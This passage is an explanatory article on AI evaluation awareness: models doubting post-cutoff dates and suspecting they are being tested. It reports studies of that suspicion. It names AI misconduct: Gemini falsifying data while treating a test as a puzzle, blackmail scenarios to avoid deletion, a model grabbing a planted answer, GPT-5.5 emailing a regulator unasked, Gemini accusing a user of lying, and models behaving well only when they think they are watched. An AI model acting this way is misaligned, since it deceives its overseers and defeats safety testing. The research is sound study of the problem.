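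One explanation is that most of what a model has read about the years after its cutoff is fiction or speculation. In text written before 2025, the year 2026 appears mainly in forecasts, plans and stories, so a news report that describes 2026 in the past tense looks most like a story. This probably makes date disbelief easier to learn and could explain why models from several companies show it. But it can't be the whole cause, because Gemini 3 Flash had the same pretraining in every run and doubted the date only after some runs.

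A second explanation is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and developers reward the successful attempts. Many of these tasks take place in artificial environments, so a model might learn to treat any prompt as an exercise. OpenAI saw something similar in one of its models. By the end of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, the model reasoned so elaborately about how it would be graded that researchers found it hard to tell whether it thought it was in training.

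The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning does not directly cause date disbelief in Gemini. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* compared the released Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that received only SFT after pretraining. The SFT-only versions scored about the same as the released models on a range of safety tests, including how often they recognized a test. Date disbelief was not one of the listed measures, but the later experiment found it in a Gemini model trained with SFT and no reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning could still have produced the trait in an earlier model whose responses Google then used for SFT.

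The third explanation is that developers train models to resist manipulation, such as instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. Such a model might treat any surprising claim as an attack, which would fit the accusation that Karpathy was trying to trick it. The DeepMind experiment gives only indirect evidence. The researchers also swapped the responses to 210 prompts that at least one model had refused, and to 2,327 prompts where a response mentioned possibly being in a simulation. Neither swap changed date disbelief more than expected from the number of prompts swapped. A general habit of suspicion therefore seems less important than how the teacher responds to dates. But refusing a harmful request is different from resisting a trick, so the explanation remains possible.

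### When a date is evidence of a test

Gemini treated the correct date as a sign of a test. Whether this is a reasonable inference depends on how often the model expects to see such dates in real use. By Bayes' rule,

P(test | date) / P(real | date) = [P(test) / P(real)] × [P(date | test) / P(date | real)].

The left side gives the odds of a test once the model has seen a date after its cutoff. The first ratio on the right gives the odds before it saw the date, and the second gives how much more common such dates are in tests than in real use.

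The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose 5% of prompts are tests and half of the tests show a date after the cutoff. If the model assumes that only 2% of real prompts show such a date, the odds are

(0.05 / 0.95) × (0.5 / 0.02) = 1.32,

and the chance of a test rises from 5% to about 57%. If the model knows that 98% of real prompts show such a date, the odds are

(0.05 / 0.95) × (0.5 / 0.98) = 0.027,

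and the chance falls to 2.6%. The same date is strong evidence of a test in the first case and weak evidence against one in the second.

For an app that adds the date to every conversation, the second assumption is much more accurate. A model might make the first if it judges what real prompts look like from its training text, where dates after the cutoff are rare and seldom refer to the present.

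A model that made the second assumption would be suspicious of a prompt with no date or with a date before its cutoff. Only 2% of real prompts would be like this, compared with half of tests, so the chance that such a prompt was a test would again be 57%. Testers who used old dates would therefore make the model more likely to suspect a test. One of Google's tests of Gemini 3 Pro was set on November 22, 2024, about two months before the model's cutoff.

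The model noticed a problem with the time of day in that test, though not with the year. The prompt gave the time as 6:00 a.m., but an email the model had just sent was stamped 8:00 a.m. In its reasoning, the model attributed this to a possible "simulation artifact", and it continued without mentioning the discrepancy.

### A simulation with two dates

Conflicting dates can also help a model correctly recognize a test. In September 2025, Andon Labs, a company that tests how well models run simulated businesses, published reasoning from GPT-5-mini. The scenario began on August 10, 2026, but OpenAI's hidden system message gave the real date, September 17, 2025. The model noticed the conflict and considered asking the user whether to "simulate starting from August 10, 2026".

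In another excerpt, the model wrote that the simulation "seems simplified" because suppliers would accept payment and deliver after only an email. It also wrote that the simulation would automatically deduct a $2 daily fee.

Andon Labs had chosen a future date so that newer models would not know about events after the scenario's date. Using the real date for each run would have avoided the conflict but made the results harder to reproduce. The company asked OpenAI for a way to override the date. An OpenAI employee was sympathetic at first, but later said that an override would not come soon.

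GPT-5-mini's suspicion was justified because it compared two dates that were both presented as current, which rarely happens in real use. Gemini had no such justification, since it compared a date with its own memory, which is always out of date. Once a model has one good reason to suspect a test, weaker clues can strengthen that suspicion. In the example above, a second, independent clue that is five times as common in tests as in real use would raise the chance of a test from 57% to 87%.

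### How often models recognize a test

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in three main ways. They look for statements about tests in a model's reasoning and answers, search its internal activations for signs that it distinguishes tests from real use, or ask it which of two transcripts comes from a test.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) applies the first and third methods to Petri, an automated testing tool. In a Petri audit, one model invents a scenario and plays everyone and everything in it except the model under test. The paper cites earlier studies in which some models voiced suspicion in 17% to 21% of such audits.

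For the third method, they gave each model an audit transcript and a real conversation and asked it to rank them by realism. If a model could not tell them apart, the audit would win 50% of the time. The table shows how often it did win, in percent, before and after the researchers made the audits more realistic:

| Model | Ordinary audit | More realistic audit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 26 |
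| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 | 23 |

GPT-5.5 almost never ranked the audit as more realistic, but it rarely voiced suspicion during an audit. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat what a model says unprompted as a lower limit on its awareness, and what it can detect when asked as closer to an upper limit. The ranking task is easier than recognizing a test during one, because the model can compare two complete transcripts and knows what to look for.

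To make the audits more realistic, the auditor proposed several versions of each step, and a copy of the model under test criticized them and chose the most lifelike. For coding tasks, the researchers also tried placing the model inside a real coding program, such as Claude Code, with the usual instructions and tools. This raised the audit's win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but to no more than 3% for the other models, so it evidently removed only some of the clues that it was a test.

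Examining models' internal values reveals more awareness of being tested than reading their output does. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion weights. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal values on prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", then used that difference to separate ordinary user prompts from benchmark questions. At the best layer, every model's AUC was above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. Benchmark questions also differ from ordinary prompts in style, so part of this score may reflect style rather than awareness of being tested.

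The models rarely mentioned tests in their responses. The share of responses with even a weak sign of test awareness ranged from 0.2% for Nemotron 49B to 6.1% for Olmo 3 32B. The internal measure also did little to predict which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed the internal values toward the "evaluator" side, three of the four models they tried this on mentioned tests more often.

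SFT increased awareness here too. In the smaller Olmo 3 model, the share of responses showing signs of awareness rose from 0.5% after pretraining to 3.7% after SFT. The internal distinction already existed after pretraining and became clearer after SFT.

Developers' reports describe the same problem in larger models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had significant rates of evaluation awareness, which the model did not always put into words. It also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models. For Claude Mythos Preview, researchers found signs in the model's internal values that it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioral tests, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on that model's system card. The figures from these studies aren't directly comparable because the scenarios and thresholds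 for counting awareness differ.

Mythos Preview's plainest statements about tests came in extreme scenarios, such as one in which a misaligned AI had stolen the model, and in scenarios that hinted at testing. Gemini's reasoning about a blackmail test pointed to how neatly the plot fitted together, with an affair, a deadline and a chief executive out of reach on a flight. Contradictions can also make a model suspect a test. Google found that when situations seemed impossible during training, Gemini 3 Pro sometimes expressed frustration and doubted that its environment was realistic, in one case writing, "My trust in reality is fading."

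### Whether suspicion changes behavior

Awareness of being tested matters for safety testing because a model might behave well only when it recognizes a test. Some evidence suggests that Claude does this. Google DeepMind cites an Anthropic system card in which Claude misbehaved less often when it mentioned a test, and more often when researchers altered its internal numerical values to suppress such remarks. Altering these values can have other effects, so the second result doesn't prove that awareness was reducing the misbehavior.

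Gemini gave a different result. Google DeepMind ran it through three sets of scenarios, including 400 runs in which ordinary work conflicted with ethics and 100 in which the model could avoid deletion by blackmailing an executive. Gemini acted unethically about as often when its reasoning clearly treated the scenario as artificial as it did overall. The average hid large differences, which depended on what kind of artificial situation the model thought it was in:

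| What Gemini took the scenario to be | Unethical actions, compared with Gemini's overall rate |
|---|---|
| A trap or an attempt to make it break its rules | fewer |
| A test of safety or ethics | fewer |
| A puzzle or a test of ability | more |
| A simulation, story or role-play | more |

In one run, Gemini identified the scenario as "a classic AI ethics test" but falsified the data anyway, calling the task "an incredibly clever puzzle". The researchers note that they found associations between Gemini's interpretation of a scenario and its behavior, but did not show that the interpretation caused the behavior. Gemini may also be more likely to interpret a scenario as a game when it is already likely to take the unethical option.

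OpenAI hid an extra, easily stolen answer in the testing software around some very hard security problems. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to take it most of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that this is weak evidence of good behavior, because Astra's reasoning mentioned how it would be graded in at least half of the runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) partly agrees, warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and that readers should take evaluation awareness into account. Even so, a model that thinks about grading is not necessarily behaving well because of it. OpenAI uses the term "oversight gaming" only when a model acts on such reasoning and undermines what the test was meant to measure.

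Ahlqvist and colleagues found that more realistic audits increased concerning behavior in Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and reduced it in GPT-5.5. Much of the change came from differences between the scenarios. In the ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, after it found evidence of wrongdoing and could not reach anyone in charge. The realistic audits never created that situation. The researchers conclude that current models rarely appear to game evaluations.

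### How little is known about the date as a cue

None of these studies measures how much the date alone contributes to a model's suspicion. The date appeared as a reason in both Gemini's and GPT-5-mini's reasoning, but a model's stated reasons do not always determine its answer. The DeepMind prompts all involved documents dated 2026, and the results cover doubt about the year, not suspicion of a test.

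*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) tests cues other than dates. It puts different notes in front of identical prompts and compares how often models refuse. One note says that the provider logs responses to improve its service, another that a safety team reviews them, and a third that the conversation is a formal safety evaluation. A fourth gives the same information as the third, but as a configuration tag. The same design would work for dates.

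Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, did change only the date, but they measured accuracy. They ran nine open models on standard tests, putting each date in 2024 in the system prompt in turn. On multiple-choice questions, none of which depended on the date, the accuracy gap between a model's best and worst dates averaged 2.5 percentage points. On school mathematics, where models write out their reasoning, the gap averaged 7.75 points and reached 14.4 for GPT-OSS-120B.

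These gaps overstate the usual effect because they compare the best and worst dates in a whole year. Accuracy did not consistently rise or fall over the year, and a date that helped one model was no more likely than chance to help another. For Llama 3.1 8B, changing the date caused about as much variation as rewording the system prompt. The date therefore seems to have acted as random noise in these tests, and the results give no evidence that the models were suspicious.

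Any test of suspicion has to account for this noise, because a model may mention a test more often on one date than on another for reasons unrelated to the cutoff. A good experiment would run the same scenarios with many dates from before the cutoff, many from the months in which people use the model, and some from years later. It would also compare runs in which the scenario's date matches the system date with runs in which it doesn't, and record behavior as well as suspicion. Varying the date is also useful because a date can act as a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently before and after it.

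### Safeguard or fault

If a model behaves better when it thinks someone is checking, always suspecting a test might make it behave better everywhere. Test results might also better predict its behavior in real use, because it would approach both in the same way. Some suspicion is reasonable, since developers do test models extensively.

The results for Gemini seriously weaken this argument. Its suspicion was associated with better behavior only when it suspected a trap or a safety test. In the published reasoning about 2026, Gemini also called the news satire, a hypothetical or a fictional setting, which are closer to the simulations and stories in which it behaved worse. No study has yet measured whether disbelieving the date leads to more unethical actions, but it can't be assumed to prevent them.

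A model can also misjudge what the testers want. OpenAI describes how a model could correctly recognize a safety test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction, including dangerous ones, in which case more suspicion would make the model less safe.

Even when suspecting a test improves a model's behavior, the improvement may not last. Gemini 3 stopped doubting the year as soon as it could search the web. Similarly, if a model behaves well because it mistakes real use for a test, strong evidence that the use is real could remove its reason for behaving well. Developers would have little evidence of how it behaves after that, because it also suspected a test when they were testing it. Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned tests so often that the results would have been unreliable.

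Rejecting the correct date also harms ordinary users. Gemini's final answers were usually sound when it had search results, but without them it accused a user of lying about the year. The consequences could be worse when a model works on its own for hours. If it is asked to respond to a newly discovered security flaw but dismisses a report from after its training cutoff as fictional, it may do nothing or treat real systems as part of a game.

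Constant suspicion is therefore better seen as a fault than a safeguard. A model should accept a plausible date, allow for some chance of a test, and act the same way whether or not it is being tested. The DeepMind experiment suggests that developers could teach models to accept plausible dates with little effort, by keeping the SFT prompts that mention dates and replacing the doubting responses with ones that treat a date after the cutoff as normal.
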